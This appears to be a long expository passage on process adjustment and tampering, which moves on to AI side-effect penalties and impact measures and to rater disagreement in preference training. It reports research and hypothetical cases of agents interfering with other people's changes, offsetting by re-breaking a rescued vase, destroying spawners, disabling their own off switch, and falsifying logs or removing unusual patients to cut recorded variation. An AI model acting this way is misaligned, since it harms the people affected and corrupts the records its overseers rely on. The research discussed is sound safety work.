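If G is between 0 and 2, the variance of m settles at a constant value V. The shock a is independent of m, so

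V = (1 − G)²·V + (L − G)²·s²

Solving this gives V = (L − G)²·s² / (G(2 − G)). The variance of the output is V plus the variance of the new shock, s², and dividing by s² gives

output variance / noise variance = 1 + (L − G)² / (G(2 − G))

Shi reaches the same formula through a longer derivation using time-series models, and plots its curve from a textbook by Box and Alberto Luceño. The table shows the ratio for four kinds of process.

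| Drift share | G = 0 | G = 0.1 | G = 0.2 | G = 0.3 | G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 2 |
| L = 0.1 | grows without limit | 1 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.81 |
| L = 0.3 | grows without limit | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1 | 1.49 |
| L = 1 | grows without limit | 5.26 | 2.78 | 1.96 | 1 |

The best gain, meaning the fraction of each deviation to correct, equals the drift share, the fraction of each disturbance that persists. If disturbances don't persist at all, the best gain is zero, as Deming taught, and full correction doubles the variance. In a random walk, disturbances persist entirely, so full correction is the best policy, although Deming used it as an example of folly.

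Even a small amount of drift eventually makes some correction better than none, but this can take many steps. Without correction, the ratio after n readings is 1 + n·L². If L is 0.3, the ratio passes 1.49, the value under full correction, at the sixth step, and doing nothing is then worse than overcorrecting every time. If L is 0.05, doing nothing remains better than full correction for about 360 steps. Deming's advice is therefore sound for a short run of a nearly stable process.

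The formula also shows that the gain need not be precise. With a drift share of 0.3, a gain of 0.2 adds only 3% to the variance. *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* reports a simulated process with a drift share of 0.5. By the formula, a gain of 0.2 then adds 25% to the variance, or about 12% to the standard deviation, yet the two corrected series looked much alike. The article attributes the 0.2 to Box and Luceño, who suggest it as reasonable for a range of practical situations. It would be a poor choice for a random walk, where it nearly triples the variance.

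The formula assumes that a correction takes full effect by the next reading and costs nothing. *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) uses simple examples to show that the best scheme depends on the disturbance, how quickly the process responds and the various costs. Routine adjustment still has critics. *Can We Adjust Our Way to Quality?* (Wheeler, 2023) restates Deming's warning that people can make things worse by trying to do better.

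### Telling drift from noise

To choose a gain, an engineer has to estimate the drift share. One way is to take a record of the process without corrections and compare readings that are close together with readings that are far apart. In a stable process, two readings fifty steps apart differ no more, on average, than two neighbouring ones. With a drift share of 0.3, the average squared difference is about four times as large at fifty steps as at one. Shi recommends plotting this difference against the number of steps between readings. The plot, called a variogram, levels off for a stable process and keeps rising for one that drifts.

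Control charts exploit a similar difference. Shraim gives the usual formula for the limits when readings come one at a time:

limits = average ± 2.66 × average difference between successive readings

For the undisturbed catapult, the average difference between successive results was 2.08 inches, which puts the limits about 5.5 inches either side of the average result. Slow drift hardly affects these differences, so it doesn't widen the limits much, and a drifting process soon crosses them. Box used limits calculated this way to show that the metal film was badly out of control.

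As Shi points out, once corrections begin, the engineer sees only the corrected output, which looks stable if the corrections are good. Somebody who looked at that output alone might conclude that the process had never needed correcting. An engineer who logs the adjustments and knows how much each one changes the output can subtract their total effect and recover what would have happened without them. An agent that learns what is normal from a world it has been correcting could do the same if it records its own actions and can estimate their effects, though the effects of adjusting a valve are easier to estimate than those of intervening in a village.

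An operator can detect tampering using only the errors that remain after correction. When the gain equals the drift share, each error is independent of the last. Successive errors tend to have the same sign if the gain is too low and to alternate in sign if it is too high. Under full correction of a stable process, successive errors have a correlation of −0.5.

### Rules for holding back

Shewhart's control limits are the oldest constraint that engineers have put on correction. Box accepts them for finding faults but thinks they are a poor guide to when to adjust a process. A control chart works like a significance test: it is used to check whether anything has changed. To adjust a process, the operator instead estimates where it is now and cancels the difference from the target. Waiting until a deviation is statistically significant before correcting it may lead to a much larger mean squared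 error than necessary.

A gain below one deals with this by spreading the correction over many readings. Without further shocks, a gain of 0.2 would remove 20% of an offset after one reading, 67% after five and 89% after ten. The operator therefore eventually corrects almost all of a lasting shift, but makes only a small correction for a passing shock and then gradually reverses it. Shi shows that correcting a fixed fraction of each error amounts to forecasting the disturbance with an exponentially weighted average and cancelling the forecast. Each new reading has a weight of G, and the weight of every older reading is multiplied by 1 − G at each step.

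Engineers sometimes choose a gain even lower than the drift share, because large adjustments have drawbacks of their own. If the drift share is 0.4 and the engineer will accept a standard deviation 5% above the minimum, the formula gives a gain of about 0.21 instead of 0.4, and the typical adjustment shrinks by nearly half. This reduction matters more when a process responds slowly. An operator who sees only part of a correction's effect may correct again before the rest arrives, as people do when a shower is slow to change temperature. Shi reports that in slow processes the scheme with the smallest error often requires excessive adjustment, and that gentler schemes do almost as well.

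If each adjustment costs money, for example because it means stopping a machine or replacing a tool, the operator can use a dead band, a range around the target within which no correction is made. In Box's version, the operator updates the weighted average after each reading and adjusts only when it leaves the band. On the metal film, this meant adjusting once every fourteen readings instead of after each one, and it raised the mean squared error by about 18%. A dead band is usually much narrower than a pair of control limits, because its width balances the cost of adjusting against the cost of being off target and doesn't depend on whether a deviation is statistically significant.

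A dead band leaves small departures from the norm uncorrected, whether or not anyone values them. Large departures still trigger a correction, even when a harmless outlier has pushed the average out of the band. A designer could treat the loss of legitimate variation as a drawback of adjustment, which would widen the band. But someone would have to estimate how much that loss matters, and that can't be worked out from the readings.

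The statistician Frank Grubbs studied a different problem in 1954. A machine is slightly off target after setup and stays there until someone adjusts it. The size of the setup error is unknown, and each part's error combines it with random scatter. Grubbs's rule is to correct the machine for all of the first part's error, half of the second's, a third of the third's, and 1/n of the nth's.

To see why this works, suppose the machine starts at an offset d. The first part's error is d + e₁, and correcting all of it leaves an offset of −e₁. The second part's error is then e₂ − e₁, and correcting half of it leaves −(e₁ + e₂)/2. After n parts, the remaining offset is minus the average of all n scatters. The setup error is gone, and the variance of the remaining offset is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Trietsch (1998), in *The Harmonic Rule for Process Setup Adjustment with Quadratic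 Loss*, notes Grubbs's proof that the rule minimizes the expected squared error at every step.

Suppose that a machine makes 100 parts and starts two standard deviations (2s) off target. If the operator leaves it alone, the setup error adds 396s² to the total squared error of the 99 parts after the first. Full correction after every part adds 99s², and Grubbs's rule adds about 5s². If the machine were perfectly set to begin with, leaving it alone would add nothing, while full correction would still add 99s² and Grubbs's rule about 5s². Grubbs's rule therefore involves a little tampering when the setup is perfect, in exchange for protection against a bad setup.

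*Small sample performance of some statistical setup adjustment methods* finds Grubbs's rule robust for short production runs, assuming the machine doesn't shift again after setup. If the machine drifts, the rule's 1/n corrections eventually become too small to keep up. *A unifying view of some process adjustment methods* unifies Grubbs's rule and several others using the Kalman filter, a Bayesian method in which the size of each correction depends on how uncertain the operator is about the current offset. With a drifting process, the gain would start high and fall towards the drift share instead of zero.

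A correction can also respond to a cause before the output changes. In feedforward control, the operator measures an incoming disturbance and compensates for it. Shi's example is a metal-film line where each new batch of raw material shifts the film's thickness. An operator who measures the batch can correct for it without waiting for bad film, and has better evidence for the correction than an odd thickness reading could provide.

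These methods work together. Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992) use feedback and feedforward to reduce the predictable part of the variation, then monitor the whole system to find and remove unexpected causes (*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*). The monitoring is necessary because a successful correction can hide a fault. A controller that compensates for a wearing part keeps the output on target until it reaches the limit of its adjustment range. Until then, the only sign of trouble is in the log of adjustments.

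### Tampering outside the demonstration

Smeds (2021) concludes in *Deming's tampering revisited* that nobody knows how common tampering is in organizations. The review covered 30 articles and was not meant to be exhaustive. Many of the articles repeat Deming's view with anecdotes, and few include data.

The better evidence comes from manufacturing and health care. In a study by Van Gestel and colleagues, novice machine operators analysed variables that didn't affect product quality and ran their machines less efficiently than experienced operators did. The novices also tended to choose whatever would get them back to the comfort of the control room soonest. Other articles describe doctors who change a dose whenever a measurement moves, and hospitals that change their routines after a rare bad outcome. One unnecessary response can lead to another, harming the patient each time.

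Smeds also proposes a new definition of tampering, which Deming had called "action on the system without action on the fundamental cause of the trouble". Smeds defines it as a response to a perceived problem that isn't directed at the fundamental cause and that makes the process or its output worse. The definition doesn't mention stable processes or common causes, so that people who don't use statistics can apply it.

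The operator of the metal-film process doesn't act on the fundamental cause of the drift, which nobody could find. By Deming's wording, every adjustment is therefore tampering, even though together the adjustments cut the error by more than four fifths. With Smeds's added condition, they aren't tampering, because the output improves. That seems the better result, but the definition now depends on how people measure deterioration and where they look for it. Smeds cites a national reform of Swedish health care that would have looked like a success to anyone who measured only the patients it targeted. Their waiting times got shorter, as intended, while waiting times and quality of care got worse for other patients.

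### What the funnel operator cannot do

The funnel operator can adjust only the aim. Under any rule, the funnel's position depends on past drops, and the scatter of the next drop is independent of them. The variance of the result is therefore the variance of the funnel's position plus s², so it can never fall below s². The same lower limit applies to a drifting process, where the ratio in the formula is never less than 1. Moving the aim can add variation or remove the drift, but it can't reduce the scatter.

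An AI agent may also be able to remove the source of the scatter or alter the measurements. Suppose crowds come to the village hall on a random 30% of evenings and raise the temperature by three degrees. If the agent controls only the heating and each evening corrects for the full error of the evening before, it turns the heating down after a crowd and leaves the next group cold. The standard deviation of the temperature rises from 1.4 degrees to 1.9. If the agent also controls the locks, it can reduce the standard deviation to zero by keeping everyone out. It could also make the recorded standard deviation zero by writing the target temperature in the log every evening.

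Deming also recommended removing the source of variation, and Shraim's students steadied the catapult this way, though Shraim allows that practice may have contributed. This is rarely a problem in manufacturing, because customers want car parts to be a consistent size. Shi calls variation "the enemy of process improvement" and says that without it there would be no quality problems. Smeds thinks this attitude is out of date for services, where customers want different things and a good process has to accommodate them.

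Box says that once a hospital has found the best way to take blood pressure, it should take it that way every time. This is surely right, and it makes real differences between patients easier to see. But suppose a hospital asks an agent to reduce the variation in its recorded blood pressures. Suppose the patients' true pressures have a standard deviation of 15 units, and careless measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 8. Variances add, so the records have a standard deviation of √(15² + 8²) = 17. Perfect technique would bring this down to 15. Any further reduction has to remove real differences between patients from the records, for example by turning away unusual patients or repeating a high reading until a lower one turns up.

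Deming's argument predicts tampering directly from the gain and the drift share, but it predicts suppression only when somebody misclassifies a cause, for instance by treating a patient's dangerously high blood pressure as a measurement error. The theory of control charts and feedback gives the agent no reason to stop at 15, so that figure has to come from knowledge of the patients. Without that knowledge, the hospital could plot the agent's records on a control chart and see only steady improvement.

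## Counting only the changes an agent causes

An agent that minimizes surprise locks the village hall because it counts any crowd as a deviation, whether or not the agent caused it. Some researchers who study side effects, which are changes an agent makes that its task doesn't require, think the agent is using the wrong baseline. If it instead compared the world with how it would have been without the agent, people who came of their own accord would not count as a deviation, and the agent would have no reason to keep them out.

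Krakovna and colleagues use the penalized reward described earlier, r − β · d(s, b). They treat the baseline b and the deviation measure d as separate choices and trace different kinds of bad behaviour to each. They attribute interference to the choice of b.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. This is adequate where only the agent changes anything. To test environments that also change on their own, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world called Sushi, in which a conveyor belt moves a dish one square each time the agent acts. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With this baseline, the agent took the dish under two of the three deviation measures they tried.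 Sushi that has been eaten can't be used for anything else, and the penalty counts that loss against the agent even though the agent didn't cause it.

An inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But this baseline causes a different problem in a second grid world, Vase, where a belt carries a vase towards a drop and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

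The incentive to break the vase can be tiny. Suppose the agent measures deviation as 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of steps it would need to reach the baseline state, and it could break the vase in four steps. The deviation is then about 0.04 at every step the vase stays whole. This is far less than the 50 points, but the agent has already collected those, so nothing is left to offset the incentive.

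Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares the result of its latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing instead. Once it has saved the vase, the next baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent has no reason to break it.

Some effects are delayed, so the agent has to compare future states too. If it puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The agent therefore uses a model of the world to simulate two futures, one in which it takes the action and one in which it does nothing, with no further action in either. It then compares these simulations, known as inaction rollouts.

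### Measuring what a change takes away

The choice of deviation measure d also requires care. The simplest measure, unreachability, is how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. Let R(x; y) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the quickest route from state x to state y, and let it be zero if there is no route. (In a world with chance events, R is the best expected value.) Then

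d(s, b) = the average, over all states y, of max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

The agent receives a penalty for every state that has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. With γ at 1, only permanent losses of reachability add to the penalty.

A third grid world, Box, shows how the unreachability and relative reachability penalties differ. A box blocks the agent's way. If the agent takes the short route, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box stays permanently. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to a place where it can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either route, so the unreachability penalty is at its maximum for both and the agent takes the short one. Suppose that pushing the box into the corner makes 60 of 100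 states unreachable, and pushing it to the other place makes only 10 unreachable. With γ at 1, the relative reachability penalties are 0.6 and 0.1, so the agent has a reason to take the longer route.

Turner and colleagues generalized this idea. Their measure, attainable utility, looks at how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, each given by an auxiliary reward function:

penalty = the sum, over auxiliary goals i, of | Qᵢ(act) − Qᵢ(do nothing) |

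Here Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on goal i after taking the action. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, multiplies by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward. Suppose an agent could earn 10, 8 and 2 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 10, 5 and 4 after acting. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 and the values for doing nothing add up to 20, so with λ at 0.67 the method subtracts about 0.17 from the task reward.

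The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from doing so. But penalizing gains also penalizes the agent for making improvements.

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in the three worlds, using simple agents trained for 10,000 episodes. The table combines their results.

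| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, γ below 1 | fails Box | fails Vase and Box | fails Box |
| Unreachability, γ = 1 | fails Box | fails Box | fails Box |
| Relative reachability, γ below 1 | fails Sushi | fails Vase | passes all |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1, losses only | fails Sushi | passes all | passes all |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1, losses and gains | fails Sushi | fails Vase | passes all |
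| Attainable utility, losses only | fails Sushi | mixed on Vase | passes all |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | fails Sushi | fails Vase | passes all |

Unreachability measured from the starting state passes the Sushi test only by accident. The belt never runs backwards, so whatever the agent does, it can't return to the start and its penalty stays at the maximum. The only combination that uses plain inaction and passes all of these tests failed a further one, in which the agent disabled its own off switch.

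Turner and colleagues varied only the baseline in their method. The agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state, and it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt when the baseline was inaction. It did neither with the stepwise baseline. The researchers drew the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough in one of their test environments.

This is good evidence that the baseline causes interference, at least in worlds built to reveal it, but weaker evidence that stepwise inaction would work elsewhere. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also set the weight β for each penalty to the value that did best on a hidden score that included safety, and a designer outside a grid world would have no such score.

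### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a busier test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is alive or dead and changes by fixed rules. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all others stay as they are. The agent moves around a 26-by-26 grid, adding or removing living cells next to it. In some levels it earns three points for each living cell it adds to a marked area, and in others one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns, which are harmless and fragile, lie in between. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random, so the yellow patterns soon grow back if the agent disturbs them. Neither green nor yellow cells affect the agent's reward.

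The researchers trained neural networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Some agents had no penalty, while others lost λ points for each cell that differed from its starting value and got the points back if they restored it. The penalty did not apply to cells that held the agent or its goals. Each agent then played 100 fixed levels of each type ten times.

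To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley recorded how often each kind of cell occupied each place over 1,000 states after the agent had finished. They compared this with a run in which the agent never acted. A score of zero means no disturbance, though the yellow patterns score about 0.1 by chance alone.

| Task | λ | Share of task done | Green disturbance | Yellow disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
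| Create, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Create, with spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
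| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty protected the green patterns but made the agent somewhat worse at its task. With spawners, the unpenalized removal agent disturbed the yellow patterns no more than chance would. At a λ of 0.5, green disturbance fell slightly, but yellow disturbance rose to 0.91 and the average episode grew from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the penalty encouraged the agent to destroy newly grown patterns because this brought the grid closer to its starting state. They add that in an otherwise empty region, such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create anything.

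If a spawner keeps 40 new cells alive, the agent loses roughly 20 points at a λ of 0.5, as much as it would gain by removing 20 red cells. If the agent destroys the spawner, it changes one cell and loses half a point.

This is the clearest case here of agents learning from a deviation penalty to suppress harmless variation they would otherwise have ignored. The jump between the two yellow figures is far larger than the variation in scores between levels, which had standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.18. The effect is much less clear in the creation task, where it appears only at the largest penalty, when the agent had almost stopped working.

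Wainwright and Eckersley chose the starting state as their baseline because it was easy to compute, and they expected it to do badly in a changing world. They didn't train an agent with another baseline, so their results don't show whether a different one would have preserved the yellow patterns. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli later applied attainable utility to four SafeLife tasks. They found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid negative side effects, which makes the approach look more practical than the grid worlds alone suggest.

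### Clinginess

Turner had already used the name "clinginess" for an agent's tendency to prevent changes, whether it or other people would cause them. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) presents clinginess as one side of a dilemma. An agent that penalizes itself for all effects on the world has a reason to stop other people from causing them. But if it ignores the effects other people cause, it has a reason to get them to act on its behalf. For example, if the hall's agent were penalized for locking the doors but not for a caretaker's decision to lock them, it could persuade the caretaker to lock them.

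In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), Turner considers penalizing every departure from the history that would have happened if the agent had done nothing. He calls the result a different kind of clinginess, because it ties the world to one particular history. Suppose the hall's agent puts the timetable online and a chess club starts coming as a result. An inaction baseline counts the club's visits as a deviation the agent caused, which gives the agent a reason to get rid of the club.

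This is a gap in the view, because the best results of an agent's actions are often people's reactions to them. A stepwise baseline partly fixes this. Once the timetable is online, the next baseline includes the chess club, so the agent gains nothing by discouraging it. But if the agent's rollouts predict the club in advance, the club adds to the penalty for publishing the timetable, and the agent will prefer to publish it where few people look.

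Turner came to think that the dilemma arises from trying to count effects on the world at all. Partly for that reason, he proposed attainable utility, a measure that concerns the agent's own abilities. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the objection that an agent that must not increase its own abilities can build a second agent without that limit, or persuade a person to act for it. Either workaround brings back the other side of the dilemma.

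### A proof that keeping options open can mean interfering

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because they can prevent the agent from doing something else people later want in the same place. For example, if the agent breaks a vase, it can't later put flowers in it. So they reward the agent for remaining able to complete future tasks that it doesn't yet know. Each future task is to reach some state, and being able to reach it in n steps is worth γⁿ.

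An agent with this reward avoids breaking things, but it can also gain by stopping other people from using things up. The proof needs only two states. In the sushi example, the dish is on the belt in the first state, and somebody has eaten it in the second. If the agent does nothing, the world moves to the second state and stays there, but the agent can interfere to keep it in the first.

Let F₀ be the probability that the future task requires uneaten sushi, and F₁ the probability that it requires the sushi to be gone. From the first state the agent can do either, the second after one step's delay, so its position is worth F₀ + γF₁. From the second state it can do only the second task, which is worth F₁. Interfering therefore pays whenever

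F₀ + γF₁ > F₁, which means F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁

With γ at 0.99, even an agent with no preference for the sushi interferes unless the task without sushi is at least 100 times as likely as the task with it.

To rule out an incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues first define it. A baseline policy describes what happens by default, such as doing nothing. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when it has no task, some other policy would get it more reward than the baseline policy.

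The remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy all along. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once the reference agent could have finished it too. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the credit is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. In the example, an agent that saves the sushi earns nothing for the sushi task, because the reference agent can never complete it. For the other task it earns γF₁, which is less than the F₁ it would have earned by letting the person eat. In any deterministic world, no policy can earn more of this reward than the baseline policy, because the larger of n and n′ is never smaller than n′.

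The researchers then trained agents in the Sushi world. A version that computed the reward exactly interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never interfered with it. A version that estimated the reward with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it. The reference agent did not change the number of side effects in the other test worlds.

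A proof about incentives applies to an agent that actually maximizes its reward. In a note on a web page for *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner has since called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals, because reward shapes an agent during training and the agent need not pursue it. The warning is fair, though the SafeLife agents behaved much as their incentives would predict.

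### When the default depends on chance

The proof fails when the default outcome depends on chance. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen on those occasions and protect the vase on the others, so it has to compare the world with what would have happened on that occasion rather than with an average over all the possibilities.

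If a do-nothing baseline is an average, the agent can still gain by keeping everyone out of the village hall. Suppose that, without interference, 100 people come on 30% of evenings and nobody comes on the rest. The baseline is then 30, although attendance is never 30 on any evening. If the agent leaves the hall alone, attendance differs from the baseline by 70 on busy evenings and by 30 on empty ones, or 42 on average. If the agent locks the doors, attendance is always zero, which lowers the average difference to 30.

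In a simulation, a designer can fix the random numbers and replay the same evening without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulation. Sometimes an agent can use evidence such as the hall's booking diary, but to rely on it, the agent needs to know why people come.

### What counts as doing nothing

Every baseline except the starting state assumes that "doing nothing" can be defined. Driving a car is the standard counterexample. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that an agent that compares each action with inaction may decide that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive thing to do. Krakovna and colleagues' first paper describes a second problem. On a winding road, letting go always leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

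The second problem matters more for legitimate variation, because smaller losses aren't counted when the default is disastrous. If an agent has run the hall's heating all winter, doing nothing may mean burst pipes and a closed building. The choir couldn't meet there in that case, so turning it away doesn't count as a loss.

A better default for the car would be to keep following the road, but specifying that default requires the designer to know about roads. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that doing nothing is well defined in toy worlds but much less so in the real world, and called this a possible obstacle to using such measures.

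### Delayed effects and useful undoing

In the same interview, Krakovna no longer favoured the stepwise baseline that did so well in the Sushi, Vase and Box tests. An example from the future-tasks paper shows why. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. In an inaction baseline that runs from the beginning, the vase is still intact, so this baseline rewards the agent for closing the door.

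Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful because the agent opened the door only as a means to its task. Putting the vase back on the belt would undo the task itself. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to make this distinction. If the agent were rewarded for every moment the vase was intact, instead of once for lifting it, it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

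Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that this would work for larger tasks. A cure for cancer is meant to let people live longer and do all sorts of things with the extra years, and no designer can list those things in a reward function. An agent with an inaction baseline would treat anything left off the list as a deviation to undo. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and didn't have a good answer. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise that gives the agent a reason to undo only its recent effects. Undoing old ones is more dangerous because people have made decisions that depend on them.

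### Penalties for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to adapt these ideas to language model agents that act by calling software tools. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a penalty modelled on attainable utility to compare each proposed action with a cautious default. The penalty's weight rises after harmful outcomes and falls after harmless ones.

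*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a narrower penalty, on harmful favours. Its agents could do favours for one team that might break something for an absent team. The penalty cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer requests, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. If both figures cover the same requests, harmless favours rose from about 43 to about 54 per 100 requests, so the penalty mostly seems to have changed how agents helped. The paper also tested telling agents about errors their earlier changes had caused, which helped them keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so.

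That penalty avoids clinginess because it applies only to harm from the agent's own favours. But somebody had to decide in advance whose losses counted, and general measures such as relative reachability were meant to make that decision unnecessary.

Other developers restrict the agent's actions instead of changing its reward. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system called POLAR that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. It also describes a common standard for connecting models to tools, which lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Blocking calls gives the agent no reason to stop other people from changing things, but it depends on knowing which calls are harmless, and even reading can have consequences. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in situations where reading something can permanently prevent them from making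 a change they need to make. Its researchers knew of no earlier benchmark in which reading affected what an agent could do later.

### When the outliers are the agent's job

A do-nothing baseline discourages an agent from interfering with what it didn't cause. This doesn't help when the agent's task is to deal with deviations it didn't cause, as with the radiation monitors. If the agent does nothing, the faulty reading and the genuine spike both stay in the table, so replacing either one counts as the agent's change. Suppose the agent earns one point for each anomaly it removes and loses β points for each value it changes. It replaces both readings when β is 0.5 and neither when β is 1.5, and no value of β makes it fix the fault and keep the spike. A dead band would spare small anomalies, but this spike is large. An agent asked to make an omelette is rightly allowed to break eggs because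 the task rewards it, and the same reasoning here allows the agent to erase a genuine radiation reading.

The deviation measure can still favour corrections that people can reverse. Relative reachability penalises an agent for overwriting the only copy of a reading, because every state that contains the original becomes unreachable. If the agent saves a copy first, the penalty is small or zero, since somebody can restore the original. However, the penalty doesn't ensure that anyone checks the corrections.

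The agent needs to know what people care about to tell the fault from the spike. Naiff and Goel describe an agent which calculates that its work will slightly shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. By 2021, Krakovna doubted that any measure of impact could be useful without information about human preferences. In an example she mentioned from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The agent causes the spill whatever the water is, but people may not care if it is ordinary and may care a great deal if it is special in some way.

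## Whether a difference is an error or part of the goal

A goalkeeper who stands in unusual places may also stop more shots than anyone else. In *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis on teams of software agents that play simulated football, Lybäck (1999) imagines a coach who classes such a goalkeeper as abnormal and drops them, which makes the team worse. Lybäck calls the coach's standard a degenerate group norm because it treats the median as the best possible value and every departure from it as unwanted.

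A control chart might flag the goalkeeper's odd positioning and lead the coach to a specific cause, the goalkeeper's technique, but it can't show whether the technique is any good. Lybäck borrows a different test from psychology, the maladaption criterion, under which behaviour is a fault only if it harms the performance of the individual or the team. Lybäck argues for this criterion, but the thesis's one small experiment didn't test it.

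The criterion needs a measure of performance that doesn't depend on how common something is. In football, that measure is goals. For many questions people ask a language model, developers have no equivalent count, so they judge answers by people's opinions of them, which differ.

### When raters disagree

Developers train most language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare or score answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When raters disagree, developers often take a majority vote or an average. This makes the group's typical judgment the norm and treats dissenting ratings as noise.

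Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate errors, such as misclicks and misread instructions, from disagreement that comes from ambiguous questions or differing values. Clearer instructions can reduce the errors. The rest, they argue, is a Selbstzweck, German for an end in itself, so developers should keep it whether or not it improves a model's performance. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

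The largest body of evidence here is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Scores might differ only because people ask different things, so the researchers looked for groups of nearly identical prompts. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such groups. In the US sample, participants usually saw four answers at once, and the most popular model would win 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people would still prefer another answer more than half the time.

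PRISM's participants were all English-speaking online workers, and the researchers steered many conversations towards values and controversial topics. PRISM is therefore good evidence that people differ on such topics, but it doesn't show how often they differ in everyday use.

Raters can also find several answers acceptable at once. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year Malaysia became independent, which is 1957 if the question refers to the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it refers to the formation of Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts, with three answers per prompt and three people judging each. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, so a system that kept only the top answer would discard one that most of the judges accepted.

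That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some of them show a coherent local or practical point of view behind a discarded answer.

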